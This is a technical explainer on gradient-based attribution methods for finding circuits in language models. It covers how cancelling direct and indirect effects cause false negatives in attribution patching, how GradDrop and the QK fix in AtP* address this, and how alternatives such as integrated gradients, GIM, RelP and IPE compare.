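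The median of 0 for all neurons means that at least half of them had no direct effect on this prompt. Any cancellation in those neurons must be between indirect paths, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects is only part of the problem.

This evidence is limited to three neurons on one pair of prompts, and the neurons were selected because GradDrop had corrected them. A high ratio also shows only that the true effects oppose each other, not that the gradient estimate was wrong for one of them.

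#### Balance in other models

Other experiments show that partial offsetting is common, but they don't test whether it leads to false negatives. *The Hydra Effect* compared the direct effect of removing an attention layer with the response of the layers after it. Past layer 13, the response made up for only part of the loss on average, which would leave a total effect well below the direct effect but not close to zero.

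Averages can hide individual components whose positive and negative contributions cancel more completely. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* looked at single heads on general text. Head L20H14 in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relation to how much the correct token's logit changed when the head's output was replaced. Later parts of the model may have offset the head's direct effect almost completely.

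The same paper found that offsetting can happen even when no later layer responds. The final layer norm divides the stream by a scale S that depends on its size. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the new scale S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, and removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Across several models, the layer norm compensated for roughly 30% of heads' direct effects on the tokens where those effects were largest, but the amount varied so much that this figure is only a rough guide. The final layer norm lies on every path, including the direct one, so splitting the gradient by layer doesn't isolate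 this effect.

### Saturation: a small score without cancellation

Attention saturation can also give an important component an attribution score near zero, but for a different reason. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it could attend to, and the softmax turns the resulting attention scores into attention weights. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in the attention score barely changes it, so the gradient is near zero. A patch can change the attention score by much more, which can change the weight substantially in a way the gradient doesn't capture.

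If a key receives an attention weight of 0.001 on the clean prompt and the patch raises its score by 10, its weight rises to about 0.96. The gradient predicts a rise of only 0.01, which is almost 100 times too small. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a small weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

The key influences the output only through the attention weights, so the flat softmax shrinks the key's score on every path. In cancellation, by contrast, some path scores are large and only their sum is small. Adding up the absolute values of the path scores would therefore reveal a cancelled component but not a saturated one. Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation separately, by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

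On the Barcelona prompt, this correction and GradDrop both reduced false negatives among attention components in Pythia-12B, and this correction accounted for most of the improvement. Many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose patches caused large changes in attention, as saturation would predict. Cancellation seems to have been less common there. Saturation in the attention softmax can't explain the neuron false negatives in the same way, because a neuron's output doesn't feed into a single softmax.

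## How does GradDrop counter cancellation, and how well does it work?

If a component's score is close to zero because a later layer's response cancels its effect, removing that response should reveal the rest of the effect. GradDrop removes each layer's response in turn and averages the absolute scores. It is one of the two changes that turn attribution patching into AtP*. The other is a correction for saturated attention, which Kramár and colleagues call the QK (query-key) fix.

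### The algorithm

GradDrop starts from the same two forward passes as attribution patching. In a model with L layers, it then has four steps:

1. Choose a layer, and run the backward pass with the gradient on that layer's output set to zero at every token position.
2. Multiply each component's change in activation by its new gradient, which gives every component a score without that layer.
3. Repeat for all L layers.
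4. Add up the absolute values of each component's L scores and divide by L − 1.

Writing S_ℓ for a component's score with layer ℓ dropped, this is

GradDrop score = (|S_1| + |S_2| + … + |S_L|) / (L − 1)

For a set of prompt pairs, the final score is the average over pairs. Setting the gradient to zero is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value, so the patch can't change it. S_ℓ omits every path through layer ℓ from the sum over paths and keeps the others unchanged.

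The divisor is L − 1 because one of the L scores is always zero. A component can reach the output only through its own layer's output, so dropping that layer removes the component's whole effect. If a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and no indirect effect, the other L − 1 scores are all 1.00, and dividing their sum by L − 1 gives 1.00.

#### A worked example

In the last section's invented example, attribution patching adds the component's direct effect of 1.00 to an overstated indirect effect of −0.99 and gives 0.01 instead of the true 0.10. Suppose the model has 12 layers and all of the indirect effect passes through one later layer.

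| Layer dropped | What remains | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| The opposing layer | Direct effect | 1.00 |
| The component's own layer | Nothing | 0 |
| Each of the other ten | Both effects | 0.01 |

The scores add up to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10, which matches the true total only by coincidence. In a 36-layer model, the same component would score (1.00 + 34 × 0.01) / 35 = 0.04, because the one informative score is averaged with more scores of 0.01. GradDrop still helps because it raises the component's score well above 0.01, which moves the component up the ranking so that activation patching can check it sooner.

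GradDrop would also give 0.10 if the indirect effect really were −0.99 and the true total 0.01. Activation patching would return 0.01 in that case, so the component would be a false positive for anyone looking for large total effects, but a useful find for someone looking for strong influences that offset each other. GradDrop detects large opposing effects but doesn't show whether the gradient's estimate of their sum is wrong. Kramár and colleagues note that GradDrop may partly make up for the low weight that activation patching gives to components when later layers compensate for them.

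#### Cost

GradDrop needs L more backward passes than attribution patching, but no more forward passes. Kramár and colleagues note that reusing intermediate results reduces the number of extra backward passes to (L + 1)/2. Dropping a layer changes the gradients only for components in that layer and earlier ones, so a program can reuse the ordinary gradients for later components.

Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so GradDrop needs 36 backward passes, or the equivalent of 18.5 with reuse. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, that equals 72 or 37 forward passes, compared with about four for attribution patching. This is still far less compute than patching every neuron separately, since the model has about 737,000 neurons at each token position.

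#### The missing sign

GradDrop's output has no sign, so a component with a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.99 gets the same score as one with −1.00 and +0.99. GradDrop can therefore flag a suppressing component without showing that it suppresses. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the sign may be of interest but chose to measure only the size of effects.

The scores still have their signs before the last step. In the example, the signed score rises from 0.01 to 1.00 when the opposing layer is dropped, so the paths through that layer add up to −0.99. Keeping the L signed scores would show which layer opposes the component and by how much, without extra compute. Checking the component with activation patching also gives a sign, but only for the total effect.

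### Three requirements for the score

Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for GradDrop. They justify each one partly with algebra and partly with what they consider likely in real models.

#### It should not create new false negatives

The GradDrop score shouldn't be much smaller than the attribution patching score. Let k be the number of later layers that matter to a component's effect. Dropping any other layer, apart from the component's own, leaves its score unchanged. There are L − k − 1 such layers, so

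GradDrop score ≥ (L − k − 1)/(L − 1) × |attribution patching score|

In the 12-layer example, k is 1, and GradDrop can reduce the score by at most one eleventh. A component that acts only through one later layer loses exactly that much.

The proof of the inequality assumes that the other layers have no influence at all. Kramár and colleagues also assume that k is usually small, based on earlier research on residual networks. If a component in the first layer depended on all 11 later layers, the bound would be zero and would guarantee nothing.

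#### It should not create many false positives

If GradDrop often gave unimportant components high scores, researchers would waste activation patching runs on them and might run out of compute before reaching the important ones. Let P be the sum of the absolute values of all path scores. No score with a layer dropped can exceed P, which gives an upper bound:

GradDrop score ≤ (L − k − 1)/(L − 1) × |attribution patching score| + k/(L − 1) × P

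The score can therefore become much larger only if the paths cancel heavily. With 12 layers and k = 1, tripling it requires P to be at least 23 times the attribution patching score. Kramár and colleagues say the score could more than triple, but that this is generally unlikely. They did not measure how common false positives are, because activation patching removes them afterwards.

#### It should raise scores that cancellation has made too small

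If a component has a large, correctly estimated direct effect, a much smaller true total effect, and an even smaller attribution patching score, then its estimated indirect effect must be large and opposite in sign to the direct effect. Every indirect path passes through some later layer, so dropping that layer removes the path.

To measure how much these drops change the score, define

q = (sum of the absolute changes in score when each relevant layer is dropped) / |estimated indirect effect|

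Kramár and colleagues then derive a lower bound:

GradDrop score ≥ [q × |direct effect| + (L − 2k − 1 − q) × |attribution patching score|] / (L − 1)

In the example, q = 1 and k = 1, and the bound is (1.00 + 8 × 0.01)/11 = 0.098, just below the actual score of 0.10. q is provably at least 1 if every indirect path passes through only one later layer. With longer paths, q can be smaller, because removing a layer may remove positive and negative paths together. Kramár and colleagues consider a q far below 1 possible but "intuitively unlikely".

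### Cancellation that GradDrop can miss

Two suppressing heads that back each other up could produce such a low value. In another invented example, a copying head has a direct effect of +1.00, and two suppressing heads, A and B, are in successively later layers. The paths through A alone and B alone each contribute −0.99. The path through A and then B contributes +0.99, because suppression by A leaves less for B to suppress, and this brings the total to 0.01.

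Dropping A removes −0.99 and +0.99, leaving the direct effect and the path through B, which again sum to 0.01. Dropping B gives the same result. Every score except the one for the copying head's own layer is therefore 0.01, and so is the GradDrop score. Only dropping both layers at once would isolate the direct effect of 1.00.

L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small have a weaker form of this relationship, since suppression by L10H7 reduces suppression by L11H10. Their overlap is partial, so dropping one layer should still change a name mover's score, but by less than if the other head did not respond.

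GradDrop also misses cancellation within a single layer. If two heads in the same layer contribute +0.60 and −0.60 to a component's effect, dropping the layer removes both, and the score stays near zero. If the heads are in different layers, dropping either layer leaves an absolute score of 0.60, so the GradDrop score in a 12-layer model is 1.20/11 ≈ 0.11.

This second arrangement could explain how GradDrop recovered the Pythia-12B neuron that had no direct effect. The formal argument for the third requirement assumes a large direct effect, so it doesn't cover that neuron.

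### The QK fix

For a patched query or key, the QK fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

estimate = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · gradient of the metric with respect to the weights

In the earlier saturation example, it uses the real increase in attention weight, about 0.96, instead of the predicted 0.01.

For a query, the calculation combines the corrupted query with the clean keys. Keys are more complicated because every later position can attend to them, and recomputing every softmax for each key would take too much compute on long prompts. But changing one key changes only one attention score per query, and the weights on the other positions stay in the same proportion to each other. Kramár and colleagues use this to calculate the new weights from the old ones. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute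 than two forward passes.

Combining the two parts of AtP* requires no further forward passes. The exact changes in attention weights are the same whichever layer GradDrop drops, so only the gradients need recomputing.

### What the experiments found

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. At each token position, they scored every MLP neuron in one set of experiments and each attention head's query, key, value and output separately in the other. The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct token.

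The evaluation used three single prompt pairs: the Barcelona and Beijing pair, a sentence from the name task, and two unrelated passages of web text. For attention components, it also used a set of 120 pairs of name sentences, and for neurons, a set of 100 pairs testing the choice between "a" and "an".

#### Cost of verified recall

The main measure was the compute needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. This includes computing the estimates and then activation patching the components in descending order of estimated score until all K have been found. With a perfect ranking that took no compute to produce, the total would be K forward passes.

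This measure heavily penalises a single bad false negative. Suppose attribution patching ranks four of the five most important neurons at the top and the fifth at number 20,000. Finding the first four takes about 8 forward passes, including the computation for the estimates, but finding all five takes about 20,000. If GradDrop moves the fifth neuron up to number 50, the total falls to roughly 130, including extra gradient computation equivalent to 72 forward passes. If attribution patching had already ranked the fifth neuron near the top, the extra gradients would be wasted.

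Plain attribution patching needed less compute than every alternative tested, including patching components in random order and patching them in groups, and AtP* improved on it. Kramár and colleagues report that GradDrop consistently reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

#### Neurons and attention components

GradDrop's clearest success was on neurons in Pythia-12B with the Barcelona prompt, where it greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives. The QK fix brought most of the improvement for attention components, but it can't explain the gains on neurons because it changes only the scores of queries and keys.

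The remaining errors were few. When Kramár and colleagues required a method to find only 90% of the most important components rather than all of them, the serious false negatives of AtP* largely disappeared. Whether GradDrop is worth the extra computation therefore depends on how much it matters to miss one or two large effects. On a summary measure that gives similar weight to finding the top few components and the top few thousand, AtP* scored worse than attribution patching with only the QK fix, because of the computation GradDrop requires at the start.

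Attribution patching and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, so their success didn't depend on a carefully matched pair. AtP* did noticeably worse on the name task when the researchers measured the true effects by denoising instead of noising, and they couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

#### Many prompt pairs

GradDrop helped less over many prompt pairs, because false negatives from cancellation tend to be specific to particular pairs. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values for each pair before averaging, so a component whose estimated effect nearly vanishes on a few pairs can still score highly overall. For example, if a neuron has an effect of 0.10 on each of 100 pairs, and attribution patching estimates 0.01 on five of them and 0.10 on the rest, the average is still 0.0955. GradDrop still needs a separate set of backward passes for each pair.

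#### Limits of the tests

These experiments cover one family of models and five sets of prompts. They compare rankings, so they don't show how close GradDrop's scores are to the true effect sizes. In the worked example, the score changes with the number of layers even when the component's effects stay the same, which is a good reason not to read it as an effect size. Kramár and colleagues also did not check whether AtP* finds the components that researchers had already identified by hand.

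### When to use it

Kramár and colleagues base their recommendations on the type of component and the number of prompt pairs:

| Prompts | Components | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | Neurons or attention components | AtP* |
| Many pairs | Attention components | Attribution patching with the QK fix |
| Many pairs | Neurons | Attribution patching |

For whole layers or groups of layers, they suggest ordinary activation patching when the number of runs is manageable, because the effects of larger changes are less likely to be linear. They also warn that their recommendations are best supported for settings like those they tested.

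#### Why edge scoring leaves it out

Researchers can also score the connections between components, called edges. Kramár and colleagues omit GradDrop from the method they recommend for edges, for two reasons.

Scoring edges requires a product for every pair of connected components, and GradDrop would multiply much of this work by (L + 1)/2. The extra work can be avoided for edges that end at a neuron, but edges from neurons into queries and keys would still take a lot of computation.

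The other reason is that edge scores already separate many opposing effects. In the worked example, the component's edge to the output scores +1.00, and its edge into the opposing layer scores −0.99 if a single component there is responsible. Both are easy to find. But the scores of edges leading into the component still use its total gradient, in which the two effects nearly cancel, so they can be close to zero. A method that keeps only high-scoring edges could therefore identify the component's effects but miss its inputs.

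### Bounding what AtP* has missed

AtP* can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues added a test that limits how large a missed effect could be. It patches many components at once, in random subsets, and has four steps:

1. Include each component in a subset with a small probability p, such as 1%.
2. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass and record the change in the metric.
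3. Repeat with new subsets. If there are several prompt pairs, choose one at random each time.
4. For each component, subtract the average change for subsets without it from the average change for subsets with it.

The difference estimates the component's own effect, because the other members of the subsets vary at random. For example, if the average change is −0.62 with a neuron and −0.50 without it, the neuron's estimated effect is −0.12. The estimate is unbiased if effects are additive. If pairs of components interact, the bias is p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others, so a small p is preferable.

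The next step is a statistical test for each component outside the AtP* top group. Its null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least as large as some threshold θ, and the test statistic is

t = (θ − |estimated effect|) / standard error

A large t is evidence that the effect is below θ. If the standard error in the example is 0.02 and there are many samples, 99% confidence requires a t of about 2.33, so the neuron's effect is below 0.12 + 2.33 × 0.02, or about 0.17. To cover all the remaining components, the method uses the least certain result among them and finds the lowest θ that still passes. The result might be 99% confidence that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than 0.17.

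Kramár and colleagues tried this test on Pythia-12B after setting aside the top 1,024 components. On a single prompt pair, the test detected the largest remaining false negative reasonably early. Over many pairs, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept falling as they added samples. The test is especially efficient over many pairs because one run samples both the components and the prompts, which takes much less compute than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

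The bound holds only if the effects are approximately additive and the averages are roughly normally distributed. It also applies only to total effects. A component whose true direct and indirect effects are +1.00 and −0.99 would be judged unimportant, because patching it changes the metric by only 0.01. The random-subset test can detect estimates that are wrongly small, but not large direct and indirect effects that actually cancel.

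### Independent evidence since 2024

Kramár and colleagues published AtP* in March 2024, and few researchers have tested GradDrop since. In the most direct comparison, published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues used AtP* as one of the baselines for their own correction method. They measured the effects of MLP neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B (14,336 neurons per layer) on 30 groups of prompts for each of three tasks.

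They used each ranking to choose which neurons to check by activation patching, and kept the ordinary attribution patching estimates for the rest. The error below is the sum of all absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of all absolute effects. Times are in seconds per layer.

| Task | No patching | Attribution patching ranking | AtP* ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 1.474% (0.29 s) | 1.292% (2.61 s) | 1.286% (3.46 s) |
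| Factual recall | 1.828% (0.28 s) | 1.725% (1.29 s) | 1.721% (2.69 s) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.404% (0.29 s) | 0.909% (1.67 s) | 0.898% (2.62 s) |

The AtP* ranking reduced the error by about 1% or less compared with the ordinary ranking, and took 33% to 109% longer. The two versions may have checked different numbers of neurons, because the AtP* version checked 256 per layer, while the ordinary version checked as many as it could in the running time of Zhang and colleagues' correction method.

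This is a poor test of GradDrop's main purpose, because correcting one or two rare false negatives hardly changes an error summed over thousands of neurons. But Zhang and colleagues found that the ordinary ranking, followed by activation patching, recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects per layer in their main Gemma experiments. There seem to have been few large false negatives for GradDrop to correct, even though the experiments used single prompts, where it should help most.

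Zhang and Wang credit AtP* with identifying the cancellation problem but leave it out of their main comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. They group AtP* with methods that correct for the curvature of a component's own activation function. That description fits the QK fix better than GradDrop, which changes which paths the gradient includes and doesn't correct for curvature.

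GradDrop also appears to be included in at least one general software library. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) lists "atp-gd" among 13 algorithms for finding circuits. It places "atp-gd" in its research tier, which is for methods validated only on the name task in GPT-2 and not yet tried at scale or across model families.

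## Do other corrections to gradient attribution help with cancellation?

Researchers have proposed several other corrections to attribution patching, mostly for problems other than cancellation. Integrated gradients and second-order corrections estimate a component's total effect more accurately. GIM and RelP change the backward pass, which weakens or removes some of the paths in the total. Path scoring gives each path its own score.

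In the invented example from earlier, the copying head has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90 through a later suppressing head. Its true total effect is 0.10, but attribution patching returns 0.01. A perfectly accurate estimate of the total would correct this false negative but still wouldn't show the two large effects that mostly cancel.

### Integrated gradients

Attribution patching uses the gradient at the clean activation only. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over m points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean activations:

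estimate = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · (g_1 + … + g_m) / m

Here, g_k is the gradient at a_corrupted + (k/m)(a_clean − a_corrupted). If only this component's activation changes from one point to the next, the estimate approaches the exact activation patching effect as m grows.

This helps most with flat gradients. In the earlier saturation example, the gradient at the clean activation predicts a rise in attention weight of 0.01 instead of 0.96. Averaging the gradient over five points gives 0.90.

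It also helps with curvature. For the copying head, five points reduce the error in the indirect effect from 10% to about 3%, and the total becomes 0.08. More points would bring the total closer to 0.10. But adding points would never separate the total into +1.00 and −0.90, because the gradient at every point is already a sum over all paths.

#### EAP-IG

Moving one component at a time takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task.

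Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP-IG, a version for edges that takes far less compute. They blend the input embeddings of the two prompts, run the whole model on each blend and average the gradients. Five blends were enough in practice, so the method takes roughly five times as long as ordinary edge attribution patching. But every component changes at once, so the scores include interactions between components, and the copying head's score wouldn't necessarily approach 0.10 even with many blends.

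EAP-IG also works with KL divergence from the original model's predictions as the metric, while ordinary attribution patching doesn't. On the clean prompt, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every component.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's metric that a circuit reproduces. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from ordinary edge attribution patching, though circuits from activation patching were sometimes more faithful than both. These results are for whole circuits, so they don't show whether EAP-IG recovered components that cancellation had hidden.

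### Second-order correction

Zhang and Wang add back the curvature term that attribution patching drops:

corrected estimate = δ · gradient + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H is usually too large to compute in full, but the formula needs only its product with δ, known as a Hessian-vector product. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient g in a way that allows a second differentiation.
2. Differentiate g · δ with respect to the activation, which gives Hδ.
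3. Take the dot product of δ and Hδ, and halve it.

The correction takes almost three times as long as attribution patching. The remaining error is at most proportional to the cube of the size of δ, so the correction can still fail for large patches. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and applies the correction at each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

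Zhang and Wang save time by computing the product for all components together and then splitting it up. As a result, each component's share includes its interactions with changes in the other components, which the formula for a single component leaves out.

#### Tests across five model families

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on their 14 combinations of model and task, which cover GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the error on the five largest true effects, measured as before, for five of these combinations.

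| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

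The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was Pythia-410M on the name task, where the patches were too large for a single step. Zhang and Wang could compare the five-step correction with integrated gradients using equal compute on nine combinations. The two methods were statistically tied on seven, and the five-step correction did better on the other two.

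Every method still had large errors on factual recall. Integrated gradients had an error of 41% for Gemma-2-2B, even though the exact integral would equal the patching effect.

#### When the reliability score misleads

Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides the curvature term by the estimate, so it can be high for near-balanced effects and also for components that hardly matter. For example, a curvature term of 0.0009 and an estimate of 0.0001 give a score of 9. For estimates near zero, they recommend looking at bounds on the absolute error instead.

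In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%. But this threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

The reliability score can also miss a cancelled component. In the copying example, the suppressing head starts with an attention weight of 0.50, where the softmax is steepest and its curvature is zero. The score is therefore 0, and the one-step correction leaves the estimate at 0.01. The five-step correction gives 0.097, because the curvature is no longer zero after the first step.

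#### The case of L4H11

On the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching ranks head L4H11 27th, but its true rank is 7th. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th and raises its score from 0.174 to 0.404, still well short of the true 0.765.

Zhang and Wang attribute the underestimate to the large change in the head's activation and to non-linear interactions. They don't separate the head's direct and indirect effects, so we can't tell whether cancellation played a part. Path patching could settle this. In their case study, Zhang and Wang also call L10H7 a name mover and L9H9 a negative name mover, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found, but this doesn't affect the figures for L4H11.

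#### Does AtP* use only local curvature?

Zhang and Wang's description of AtP* as a correction for local curvature fits the query-key fix but not GradDrop. In their appendix's comparison on Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the error for MLP neurons only from 35.2% to 33.8%, while the second-order correction reduced it to 11.7%. But Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region changes". They also list AtP* as needing the same compute as attribution patching, although GradDrop as Kramár and colleagues define it needs many extra backward passes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about GradDrop. Measuring error is also a poor way to test GradDrop, since its scores aren't meant as effect sizes.

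### GIM and cancellation inside attention

Opposing effects can also cancel within a single attention head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. It occurs when a head attends to several positions that carry similar information. Raising one position's attention score increases its weight but lowers the others, because the weights must add up to 1. The gradient for the score at position j is

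gradient = s_j × (sum over k of s_k (g_j − g_k))

where s_k is the attention weight on position k and g_k is how strongly the output responds to that weight. If g is the same at all the positions with large weights, the gain at one position cancels the loss at the others.

For example, suppose a head puts a weight of 0.495 on each of two positions with g = 1, and 0.01 on a third with g = 0. The gradient for each of the first two positions is 0.495 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.005. A weight near 0.5 is in the steepest part of the softmax, so saturation isn't the cause.

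The small gradient is a fair estimate of what happens when one score changes. If a patch removes one of the two positions, attention shifts to the other and the output stays almost the same. Only removing both has a large effect, so activation patching on one score at a time would miss it too.

#### The changed backward rules

Edin and colleagues therefore try to estimate the joint effect of changing several interacting parts. Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), keeps the usual forward passes and makes three changes to the backward pass:

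- **Softmax:** GIM recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2, which makes them more even. In the example, they become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The formula then gives 0.031, about six times as much as before.
- **Layer norm:** GIM treats the scale as a constant, which removes the layer-norm compensation described earlier.
- **Products:** GIM divides the gradient by the number of factors. If Q = 4x, K = 5x and x = 3, the product QK is 180, and setting x to 0 removes all of it. The gradient counts the change once through Q and again through K, which gives 360. Halving it gives the right answer.

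The rule for products strongly affects the copying head's score. The copying head influences the suppressing head's query, so the indirect path passes through two products, query times key and attention weight times value. Halving the gradient at both shrinks the estimated indirect effect from −0.99 to −0.25 or closer to zero, which raises the copying head's score to at least 0.75. The higher score makes the head easy to find but greatly overstates its total effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too crude when a component affects one factor more than the other, as the copying head does here.

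#### Results for GIM

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods. On a score that is higher when circuits perform the task better, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching. On the benchmark's other score, which uses absolute attribution values, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG.

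The softmax change, which targets cancellation most directly, may not account for much of this improvement. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and ran a related test, which measures how far a model's output falls after they replace the highest-scoring input tokens. For Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, the full method scored 0.59. It scored 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the layer-norm change, and 0.09 without the rule for products.

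Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. This is consistent with the benchmark results, because GIM is designed to estimate joint effects. Edin and colleagues note that the right choice depends on whether a change would affect all the interacting attention scores, and that they assumed it would.

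### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) also change the backward pass in *RelP*, but they aim to match activation patching more closely. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes a model's output backwards over its parts. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

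| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer norm | Treat the scale as a constant |
| Activation function | Use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Multiplicative gate | Halve the gradient |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that reduces noise or favours positive contributions |

RelP's rule for activation functions helps with flat gradients. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, has a slope of almost 0 at an input of −0.75, so attribution patching gives that input a score near zero, whereas RelP uses a coefficient of 0.23. The choice of rule for linear layers can also affect the scores of suppressing components, since a variant that favours positive contributions gives less weight to negative ones.

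#### What happens to the opposing path

RelP gives the copying head a score of 1.00. The copying head influences the suppressing head only through the suppressing head's attention weights, which RelP holds fixed, so the sum omits the opposing path. This score reflects the strong direct effect, but it is ten times the true total and doesn't show that a suppressing head is involved.

The same should apply in part to the real name movers in GPT-2 small. They increase L10H7's attention to the name they predict, and RelP leaves this path out. Edin and colleagues similarly object that an earlier method with the same attention rule may discard crucial information by ignoring changes in attention.

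#### Results for RelP

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's scores with those from activation patching on 100 pairs of name sentences in eight models. The largest improvement they highlight was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, possibly in part because RelP holds the attention weights fixed.

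In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested RelP on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP found more faithful circuits than integrated gradients in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness.

These results show that RelP can be accurate overall even though it leaves out changes in attention. But correlation depends mostly on components with large effects, so it can be high even when RelP's estimates are badly wrong for a few components whose effects nearly cancel.

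### Scoring whole paths

The most direct way to keep opposing effects apart is to score each path separately. The RevealCancel rule in DeepLIFT, a 2017 attribution method, is an early example of a similar approach. It treats positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score complete paths from the input embeddings to the logits. IPE stands for isolating path effects. For a path through components a, b and c, it calculates how a change in a's input travels along that path alone:

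Δ_a = f_a(corrupted input) − f_a(clean input)

Δ_b = f_b(clean input + Δ_a) − f_b(clean input)

Δ_c = f_c(clean input + Δ_b) − f_c(clean input)

Here, f is the function each component computes. IPE adds the last change to the final clean residual stream and measures the effect on the prediction. It runs the actual components instead of using gradients, so curvature and flat gradients don't distort the result. In the copying example, the direct path would score +1.00 and the path through the suppressing head −0.90.

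#### How opposing paths get lost again

A model has too many paths to score them all, so Brunello and colleagues start at the logits, work backwards, and extend a partial path only if its score is above a threshold. When they compared the results with the known name-task circuit in GPT-2 small, they kept only paths that raise the right name's logit. L10H7 lowers it, so such a search drops L10H7 at the first step and never reaches the paths from the name movers through it. Brunello and colleagues also left the negative name movers out of the reference circuit. Keeping paths with large absolute scores would avoid this problem but leave more paths to search.

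The benchmark requires a score for each edge, so Brunello and colleagues add up the scores of all the paths through that edge. This brings cancellation back. If both of the copying head's paths pass through the same incoming edge, that edge scores 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10.

#### Cost and results

The computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls, and Brunello and colleagues consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models. With a threshold of 0.0001, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in their reference circuit for GPT-2 small, but only 47.6% of the edges.

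*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on hidden test data for the same benchmark. On the name task in GPT-2, IPE scored 2.24 and EAP-IG scored 1.85. In Qwen-2.5, which has 24 layers to GPT-2's 12, IPE scored 0.35 and EAP-IG scored 1.63. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in the larger model.

### Which methods have researchers tested on cancellation?

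The table lists each method's result for the copying head alongside the main evidence for the method.

| Method | Score for the copying head (true total 0.10) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.08 | Circuit faithfulness |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 0.01 | Error in single effects |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | 0.10 | Error in single effects |
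| GIM | 0.75 or more | Joint effects of attention scores; circuit faithfulness |
| RelP | 1.00 | Correlation with activation patching; circuit faithfulness |
| IPE | +1.00 and −0.90 | Overlap with a known circuit; circuit faithfulness |

Only the evidence for GIM includes a direct test of cancellation, and that test covers only cancellation inside attention. Edin and colleagues searched for heads that attend to at least two positions with nearly equal influence on the output. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately, and the modified softmax gradient estimated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. The search selected cases where cancellation was likely, so the results don't show how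 often cancellation hides an important component.

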